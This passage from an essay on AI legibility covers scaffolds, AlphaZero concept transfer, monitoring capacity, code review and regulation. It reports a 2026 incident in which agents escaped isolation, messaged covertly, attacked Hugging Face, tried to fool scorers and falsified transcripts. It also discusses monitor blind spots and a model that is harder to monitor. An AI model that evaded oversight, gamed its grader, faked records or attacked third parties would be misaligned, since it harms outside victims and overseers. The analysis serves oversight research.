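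If Sutton is right, legibility is more at risk than accuracy. A model's chain of thought is in English because the model first learned from people's writing, and a system that learned mainly from experience would not have that reason to think in words. Patel thought developers could start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge needn't be a mistake in principle but had always turned out to be one in practice.

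Patel also asked whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems could do research, since the number of researchers available to hand-build solutions would then grow along with computation. Sutton doubted that such help would be useful, because the game-playing program AlphaZero had improved on its predecessor by dropping human knowledge. But he called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

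### Does hand-built scaffolding keep its value?

Engineers often surround a language model with a program, called a scaffold or harness, that divides the work into steps, assigns roles or manages a search for better answers. Scaffolds are well suited to testing for the pattern Sutton describes, because researchers can change the model while keeping the scaffold fixed, or the reverse.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared scaffolds on machine-learning competitions, giving each the same model, hardware and 24-hour limit. By far the largest gain came from letting the model open files and run commands itself, instead of returning a finished script as text, as in older designs. No further addition produced a significant improvement. In one 14-task comparison, an agent working alone in a single long session reached medal standard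 55.7 per cent of the time. Three agents working in parallel did so 52.4 per cent of the time, but this fell to 33.3 per cent when they could message one another. Most of that drop came from choosing the wrong entry to submit.

The simple agent also matched or beat four published systems with every leading model tested. A hand-built system did better only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and the margins of error overlapped.

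Results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, also suggest that the choice of scaffold matters less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores of 33.6 to 53.6 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold, and 73.2 to 77.6 per cent with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Some narrowing is inevitable as scores rise, but the share of the worst scaffold's failures that the best one avoided also fell, from 30 per cent with the older model to 16 per cent with the newer ones. A scaffold of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8 per cent. *Beyond the Model* (2026) likewise found that the advantage of complex scaffolds over this small one generally shrinks as models improve.

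The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered a prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, then tested five models on a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds. The Google and OpenAI models did not share the benefit of dividing the work among several agents. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that adding one small procedure still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on unfamiliar puzzle games and mazes, but made little difference on command-line tasks. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models to work as coding agents has replaced what scaffolds used to supply, which would explain why scaffolds have lost most of their value in programming but less elsewhere.

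The results are mixed for legibility. Engineers who remove a planner and a critic lose two messages they could have checked. But models that had improved enough to work without the prescribed procedure still used a readable interface. The most valuable addition in the competition tests was access to files and typed commands, which people designed for their own use and can read.

People may not have to build the structure by hand either. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds that helped weaker models perform better. This is a small version of what Patel had in mind, and it weakens Sutton's point that time spent building in structure is wasted.

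### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The argument's remaining claim is that people can read a system only if it uses concepts they already have. AlphaZero is a good test because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations. Some human concepts evidently appear in a strong system without anyone building them in.

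Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people don't have. They represented a concept as a direction, v, among the network's activations. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered, and looked for the v with the smallest total size, ‖v‖₁, such that

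v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the better and worse lines. The concept is therefore something that is present at least as strongly throughout the good plan as in the bad one. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

They then filtered the results with two tests. A concept had to be teachable to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions illustrating it, and it had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters. Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidates passed both. Many of the rest were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the low pass rate doesn't mean that they were beyond human understanding.

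Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, their score rose from 25 to 47 per cent, with an answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one plan, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a small pawn move, retreated the bishop, and later gave up its queen for a lasting advantage that existed only because the pawn had moved. A grandmaster had chosen the natural developing move instead.

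The study had four players and no comparison group, so it is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. The players may have just learned to expect strange moves, though people at that level look for strange moves anyway. The result still counts against the claim that people are limited to the concepts they already have.

In 2025 Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They tested a different chess network for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. Their classifiers detected the concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but typically only 50 to 65 per cent in deep ones. Guessing would give roughly 50 per cent. They conclude that the network's processing becomes less human-like as it gets closer to a move. Another possible explanation is that the late layers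 discard information they no longer need once a move is nearly settled.

Nobody designed AlphaZero to be legible, so the teaching experiment supports explaining opaque systems afterwards at least as much as designing readable ones. The experiment also didn't produce a text that anyone could check. The researchers had no names for the concepts and found them hard to describe without oversimplifying, and the grandmasters learned them from examples.

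## Readable records that nobody reads

The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero each studied a few dozen positions carefully. A company that runs thousands of AI agents can't read its records with anything like that care, even if designers have made every record faithful and easy to understand.

### How much text people can cover

Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 review of 190 studies by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. That is 14,280 words an hour. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and each writes 1,000 words an hour (both figures are assumptions). The number of people needed to keep up is

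30,000 × 1,000 ÷ 14,280 ≈ 2,100

They would have to read day and night. If they worked 40-hour weeks, the company would need about 8,800 of them, and more to allow for holidays and time to think about what they had read.

The company could check a random sample instead. If k records contain misconduct and people check a share f of all records, the chance of catching at least one bad record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

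Each bad record escapes with probability 1 − f, and the check fails only if all k escape.

| Share checked | 1 bad record | 50 bad records | 300 bad records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking a sample of records works well for faults that recur, such as a model that misreads handwritten payslips in the same way every week. It is poor protection against a single disastrous act, because a 95 per cent chance of catching one bad record requires checking 95 per cent of all the records.

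The formula also assumes that readers recognise misconduct when they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the 39 per cent in the table falls to 22. A plan divided among several agents may be even harder to spot, since each agent's record can look harmless by itself.

### Messages that people saw too late

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal server, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways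 to fool the software that would score them.

Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited chains of thought. The agents were often frank in their reasoning. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and others acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task before joining it. The messages were harder to follow because the agents had compressed their English into long strings of capitals and abbreviations that made little sense without context.

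OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes when its staff noticed this activity.

| Date (2026) | What the agents had done | What staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message during training, asking for a missing file | The report mentions no reaction |
| Around 26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed an agent doing this |
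| 27 June | Used a message board during an ExploitGym run | Responders to a security alert identified the board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Taken control of the server, which then failed | Responders took it offline, but the leaders of incident response did not learn how significant the messages were |
| 8 to 13 July | Set up a new board and attacked Hugging Face | Nobody detected it until an alert on 19 July |
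| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier |

The problem during the attack was that nobody was reading the transcripts or messages. A random 1 per cent sample of the ExploitGym transcripts would almost certainly have included at least one of the 700 attackers. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and one person would need about 158 hours, or four working weeks, to read three million tokens (roughly 2.25 million English words). The messages would have been a much better place to look, because at the height of the attack about 60 per cent of them concerned Hugging Face. A person who picked five of them at random then would have had a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one that did.

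In May and June, people did see the messages, but the runs continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. More readers would not have helped if their findings never reached someone with the authority and willingness to stop the test.

The incident also casts some doubt on the idea that a record of actions is more trustworthy than a record of reasoning. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts, so some of them developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small tests. The agents showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. If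 so, that supports the policy of not grading chains of thought.

### Who reads the code that AI writes

Software companies provide the best measurements of how reading changes when machines write. They normally ask one programmer to read another's proposed change, called a pull request, before accepting it, and their tools record who read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted changes per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its changes to AI. The number of changes had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

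| Share of changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did not read less in total. If the earlier shares held in early 2025, then out of every 100 changes, 39 received a written comment from a person and 11 received no human review. About a year later, out of 310 changes, the figures were about 65 and 99. People commented on more changes, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

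The code did not obviously get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and follow-up repairs stayed flat. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught most of what people would have caught, or perhaps the silent approvals had never caught much. He and colleagues warn that their measures would miss some defects and code that is gradually becoming harder to maintain. Staff also learn how their own system works by reviewing code, and they don't learn this when a program reviews changes they never look at. The company had an unlimited budget for AI tools and pushed unusually hard for their use, so other firms may have seen smaller shifts.

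*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written changes to public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them, and visible human participation in reviewing only 16 per cent. These figures may partly reflect projects that review very few changes of any kind. A fairer comparison comes from projects that received changes from both AI agents and people, where people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the AI-written changes and 31 per cent of the human-written ones.

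People reviewed 6 per cent of the AI-written changes without an AI reviewer, compared with 17 per cent of the human-written ones. About a quarter of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix an error, but under 2 per cent of those on human-written changes were. Duma and colleagues count remarks like "thanks" and "done" as human review, so the figures are a better measure of who took part than of how carefully anyone read.

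Changes that a person writes with AI help may be the least read. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the changes of this kind that projects accepted received no comment or review from anyone else. Changes that an AI system submitted alone attracted more attention.

When people do read AI-written code, it can take them longer, which makes the shortage of readers worse. An analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but found that AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

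### Public documents and missing readers

People left important documents unread long before AI systems wrote any. In 2008 Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor estimated that it would take an American about 200 hours to read the privacy policy of every website she visited in a year. In a 2014 study of online software shops, Yannis Bakos and colleagues found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Such a small minority is unlikely to have much influence on the terms, though some economists had argued that a minority of careful readers would be enough to keep terms fair for everyone, since sellers would not want to lose them.

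Even expert readers with free access can miss a serious fault. OpenSSL is free software that encrypts a large share of web traffic, and its code has always been public. At the end of 2011 its developers accepted a change that left out a check on the length of a message. The omission, later called Heartbleed, let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords. A second developer had reviewed the change, but the flaw still went into general use in March 2012, and nobody reported it until April 2014. Thousands of companies relied on OpenSSL, but each could assume someone else had read the code, and the project had only one full-time developer. After the flaw was reported, anyone could see the missing check in the public code and confirm that the repair was correct.

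The housing applicant is more likely to read her letter than a privacy policy. The letter concerns her own money, she can get the decision changed if the income figure is wrong, and 200 words would take her less than a minute to read. Each new decision also adds a reader, so applicants can keep up with the number of decisions in a way that a central team can't. The agency still has to look for patterns across thousands of letters.

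### Handing the reading to machines

Ordinary software can do some of the checking if the record has a strict format. The agency could search its database for every refusal within 10 per cent of the income limit. The list would include the applicant with back pay, and a clerk could check the payslips of the people on it first. Lean's kernel, which checked every line of the Riemann hypothesis proof, applies an even stricter check.

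Prose has no such format, so a company that wants machines to read chains of thought or messages has to use another language model. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and find passages worth reading, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The credits came to around $300 a transcript, although they also covered the messages and many repeated analyses. Paying a person $50 an hour to read one three-million-token transcript once would cost nearly $8,000.

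METR says the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without the AI analysts, but it also reports several problems with their work. They produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators often found hard to understand and which often failed to highlight the most important findings. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to accept an attacking agent's own view of what it was doing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

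GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the records, was also behind about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. A model from a different company would be less likely to favour the system it is checking or share its blind spots, but using one would give a competitor's model access to confidential records.

OpenAI has since made automated reading routine. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says that OpenAI monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. Inside the company, OpenAI is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation. Its earlier efforts focused on its staff's use of coding agents and largely left these out. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. If staff paged for a severe alert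 can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when people identified the message board and let the run continue.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI was judging its own product on a case it already understood. The next case may involve different behaviour, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but the drop may also be at least partly due to reasoning that gave the monitor less to flag.

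### When people read only the summary

When people read a language model's summaries of the records instead of the records themselves, much of the original problem returns, because they are relying on after-the-fact explanation even though the system was designed to be readable. The summary is one opaque model's account of another's work. It can be convincing and wrong, like the reason that the benefits office's separate method produced for the end-to-end network's refusal.

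Having records that nobody reads is still better than having only an explanation, because the records remain available to check. If a summary says that an agent asked permission before deleting a file, a person can open the transcript at that point and look. An explanation of a network's activations has no original text to open. Checking a sample of a summary's claims against the transcript can also give a rough measure of its accuracy. If 5 per cent of the claims are false, a person who checks 30 at random has a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false ones.

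Spot checks of this kind don't reveal what a summary leaves out, because if a monitor never mentions an attack, there is no claim about it to check. One way to test for omissions is to plant known examples of misconduct among the records and count how many the monitor reports. If it reports 80 out of 100, it probably misses about a fifth of similar cases, but the test provides little evidence about kinds of misconduct that weren't among the planted examples.

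A second set of records can also show what is missing from the first. METR's investigators worried that OpenAI might not have given them transcripts for every agent involved. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. They could do this only because the messages and transcripts were separate, searchable records of the same events.

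As the Uber crash showed, such records can help investigators even if nobody read them at the time, provided they survive intact. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to the server that held their messages, a day before OpenAI made the copy that METR later studied. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out. A company that wants to rely on its records after an accident would need to keep a copy that the agents can't write to.

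## Whether competitive markets would keep legible designs

OpenAI now pays for models to read its agents' reasoning, and keeping copies of the records where the agents can't alter them would add to the cost. A company will normally spend this money only if it gets enough back. But much of the benefit of a legible system goes to people who are neither its owners nor its customers. Hugging Face, for example, would have gained a great deal if OpenAI had acted on its agents' messages in time.

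### When a firm and the public want different things

Let b be what a legible design is worth to the firm that uses it, c what it costs the firm, and e what it is worth to everyone else. The firm keeps the design if b is greater than c. Society is better off keeping it if b + e is greater than c. The two answers differ when

b < c < b + e

Suppose a company sells software for deciding housing claims. A version that prints a table and a rule number saves the company $3 million a year in repairs and disputes (b). Claimants who can spot errors in their letters gain $4 million (e). The design costs an extra $2 million a year to run, which is less than the company saves, so the company keeps it if there is no better rival.

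Then a rival starts selling an end-to-end network that is cheaper and slightly more accurate, and it wins contracts that earned the company $3 million a year. Staying legible now costs the company $5 million. That is more than its own benefit but less than the total benefit of $7 million, so it drops a design that was worth keeping. A bigger lead would take more contracts and push c higher. (All these numbers are invented.)

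| Situation ($ million a year) | Extra running cost | Profit lost to rivals | c | Company's choice when b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better rival | 2 | 0 | 2 | Keep |
| An opaque rival is ahead | 2 | 3 | 5 | Drop |
| Every rival must be legible too | 2 | 0 | 2 | Keep |
| Only domestic rivals must be legible, and a foreign one takes some contracts | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Drop, if the law allows |

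The third row is the economic case for a joint commitment or a law, because the company would choose to keep the legible design if its rivals had to do the same. The model also slightly overstates what society loses from legibility. It includes all the lost profit, although much of that money goes to the rival. The real loss is what customers would have gained from the better product.

### What a legible system is worth to its owner

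Debugging is the most dependable benefit a firm gets from a legible design, because the firm that finds the fault also saves the money. Uber, for example, could repair its prediction software without retraining everything. OpenAI has another reason to value readable reasoning, because Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

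Liability is a less dependable reason to keep legible designs, because a good record can prove that a company took care but also that it knew about a problem. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that liability should depend on whether each party behaved responsibly given what it knew about the system's tendencies. If courts applied that test without also asking what a company should have known, a company could protect itself by not examining its system.

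A company that expects a legal fight over its records might prefer to have fewer of them to hand over. Patients insured by the American company UnitedHealth lost coverage for nursing and rehabilitation that their doctors considered necessary. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care had more than doubled after it introduced an algorithm called nH Predict. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports that UnitedHealth spent years trying to limit what it had to disclose, until a federal court in March 2026 ordered it to produce policies, training materials and details of its internal AI review board.

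It may also be unclear whom to sue. In TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*, James Blake of the security company Cohesity says it is currently "surprisingly unclear" whether the developer or the cloud provider is responsible when an AI system leaks data or breaks a rule on its own.

Insurers could reward legible systems with lower premiums, but in late 2025 several large American insurers instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. One underwriter told the *Financial Times* that the models were "too much of a black box". An exclusion that covers all AI gives a firm no reason to choose a legible system. Insurance also can't cover every harm. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on somebody being able to pay for the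 damage afterwards, which nobody could do after a catastrophe.

A firm gets extra credit in an audit for a readable design only if the auditor asks how the system reached its results instead of just checking its outputs.

### Whether buyers pay for it

There is some evidence that customers will pay for legibility. A 2022 study by Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert found that consumers were willing to pay for AI to be explainable, but not for it to be better for the environment.

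Companies seem to worry about opacity more than they act on it. In a McKinsey survey published in 2024, 40 per cent of respondents named explainability as a key risk of generative AI, but only 17 per cent said they were working to reduce that risk.

Neither result comes from real sales. A better test would be to sell otherwise identical legible and opaque models at different prices, but no company seems to do this. A more basic problem with relying on customers is that the housing agency buys the software, while the applicant has to live with its decisions. She can't switch to an agency with a more readable system, so her interest in a clear letter affects the sale only if the agency chooses to consider it or the law requires it to.

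### Who gets to read the reasoning

A system can also be legible to its developer but opaque to everyone else. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) criticized OpenAI because users of its o3 model tended to see only a sanitized summary of the model's chain of thought. It argued that this was a decision about whether outside auditors and the people who depend on a model should be able to interpret it. Anthropic and Google have also shown summaries instead of the full reasoning text, while some developers of open models, such as DeepSeek, show the full text.

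When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the model's reasoning text. Publishing the text would help rivals catch up, because they could train their own models on it.

The other reason has more to do with safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, declines to recommend publishing chains of thought. Its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* explains that publication could push developers to tidy up the text, and that training a model to produce tidy text could make the text less faithful. OpenAI's experience with penalising talk of cheating makes this a serious concern, but the concern doesn't apply to an auditor who reads the raw text in confidence.

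*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks for this kind of access and for four published indicators. Two cover whether the text is natural and faithful, and two cover how well monitoring works. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

Outsiders who want more than this depend heavily on the developer's cooperation. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use, including checking their chains of thought. Companies already run the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But Ansari found that these fifteen are ready only if the company cooperates, and that none of the twenty would be adequate against a capable state running the model.

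Even if competition leaves reasoning text in place, only the developer may be able to read it. The developer could still use it for debugging, but people outside the company would lose much of its benefit.

### American lenders and the duty to give reasons

Consumer credit is the best example of a market where the law requires reasons, because lenders in the United States have had to explain refusals for half a century. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Telling applicants only that they did not reach the lender's minimum score isn't specific enough.

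The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of a car counted against the applicant, the lender has to list it, even when its relevance to the loan isn't obvious.

Lenders don't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, though. They can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short or what length would have been enough. The housing applicant learned much more from her letter, which included an income figure and Rule 14.

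Lenders can also choose how to pick the reasons. Under the commentary, a lender using a scoring system can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed or the average for all applicants, among other methods. In this invented example, the bracketed figures are how far the applicant falls short.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
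|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 110 | 150 (40) | 155 (45) |
| Existing debts | 95 | 120 (25) | 145 (50) |
| Length of credit history | 70 | 80 (10) | 85 (15) |

The first method ranks payment history highest, and the second ranks debts highest. If a model has thirty factors and the letter lists four, the two methods could produce different letters. Both letters would be faithful to the scoring system, which is fully readable here.

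With an opaque model, the lender has to calculate how much each factor contributed to the score some other way, often with Shapley values. Many lenders also restrict their models so that, for instance, an extra missed payment can never improve a score, which makes the reasons easier to defend. The duty to give reasons seems to have discouraged the most erratic models without requiring readable ones. Readable scorecards existed before the duty did, since the company now called FICO was selling them by 1958.

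In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act for many lenders, told them that a model's complexity did not excuse failing to give accurate reasons. That year researchers at Stanford and the nonprofit FinRegLab tested commercial tools for generating these reasons. Some tools reliably identified important factors, but quality varied between tools and none was best at everything. A lender can appear to comply with the regulation while using a weak tool, and a refused applicant has almost no way to find out.

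The duty to give reasons was still in force in 2026. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, and that November it proposed narrowing the regulation's rules on indirect discrimination. But Congress put that duty in the Act itself, so the Bureau can't abolish it by changing its own rules.

### Europe's right to an explanation

European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what that means in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found their finances too weak.

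The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, including which personal data went into the result and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

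This is a better standard for the applicant than a list of factors, because "you would have passed with €150 more income a month" gives her something to check and act on. It still doesn't require a legible design, since a company can find that figure for any model by changing the income and running the model again, as the housing agency could with its end-to-end network. The company must also be able to describe the procedure it actually used, which is much easier if it can follow the procedure itself.

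The EU's AI Act would add duties on documentation, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring and public benefits. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for such uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, but only for high-risk systems, so it may be of little use until the postponed duties apply.

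### Astra as a test of voluntary restraint

No law required OpenAI to keep GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in words, so the dispute over the model tested what companies would do by choice. Recurrent depth could make answers cheaper, and Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that many businesses were complaining at the time about the cost of the best models.

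Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". The written norm is softer. In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum asks developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning "all else equal", and allows other considerations to override the preference. A large saving in computing costs would be such a consideration.

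Pachocki made a firmer promise at Astra's launch. According to TechRadar, he said that OpenAI would not accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a certain level" and would "withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence". Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki has also warned against a race into unmonitorability, and that he co-wrote Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to consider how their design choices affect monitorability.

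The pledge, as quoted, doesn't specify the level, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell when the company has reached it. Presumably OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was within its limit, although the model was even harder to monitor in some tests.

OpenAI showed some restraint. It published Astra's poor monitorability results, and it had paused its largest training run for several weeks to tighten security, which was expensive. But each week that a company holds back, Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so how strict those requirements are can depend on the least careful competitor.

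Spending commitments add to the pressure. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing over the coming decade, and it can't cancel about 80 per cent of that. It would owe that share, roughly $414 billion, even if a safety concern delayed its next model.

The pressure might matter less if models were becoming safer anyway, but the evidence for that gets weaker as monitoring gets worse, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to check whether it is safer. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, raises the possibility that models are becoming both safer and harder to monitor. OpenAI makes both claims about Astra.

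*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that developers must not make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinize, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. It opens with incidents from 2026, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department. The Hugging Face investigation supports the paper's concern. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. If the agents had used latent reasoning, investigators would still have had the commands but much less evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

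A week after Astra's launch, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) described what a checkable promise might include. Companies would report "opaque serial depth", which is roughly how many consecutive steps a model can take before it has to write something down. They could state it as a multiple of a well-known open model's depth, which would reveal little about their own model's design. An outside evaluator could verify the figure by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims.

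The reports would cover unreleased models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, since a company can abandon a bad architecture more easily at the research stage. Each company would also publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability, and let outsiders test whether its models can reason without revealing that reasoning. Companies could still build opaque models, but they could see whether their rivals were doing so.

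### Commitments and bills up to December 2026

The main joint commitment of 2026 doesn't go that far. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

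Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" that left questions unanswered. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to hold a first board review by then. None of the reported terms requires a company to keep its models' reasoning readable. An auditor could ask for that, or could accept tests of behaviour instead.

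State law comes closer to requiring evidence. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government the power to verify their claims. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further on monitorability. According to Constantin, it has developers file the reports that Korbak and colleagues recommended with the EU's AI Office.

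The state laws may not last. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. By his account, it would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. Wiblin criticizes the draft, and it could change.

A strong federal law would also be hard to pass. After the November elections the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could find the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. He sees more hope for whistleblower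 protections, compulsory incident reports and "kill switches". These could be useful, but they wouldn't make any model easier to understand.

### The case against mandates

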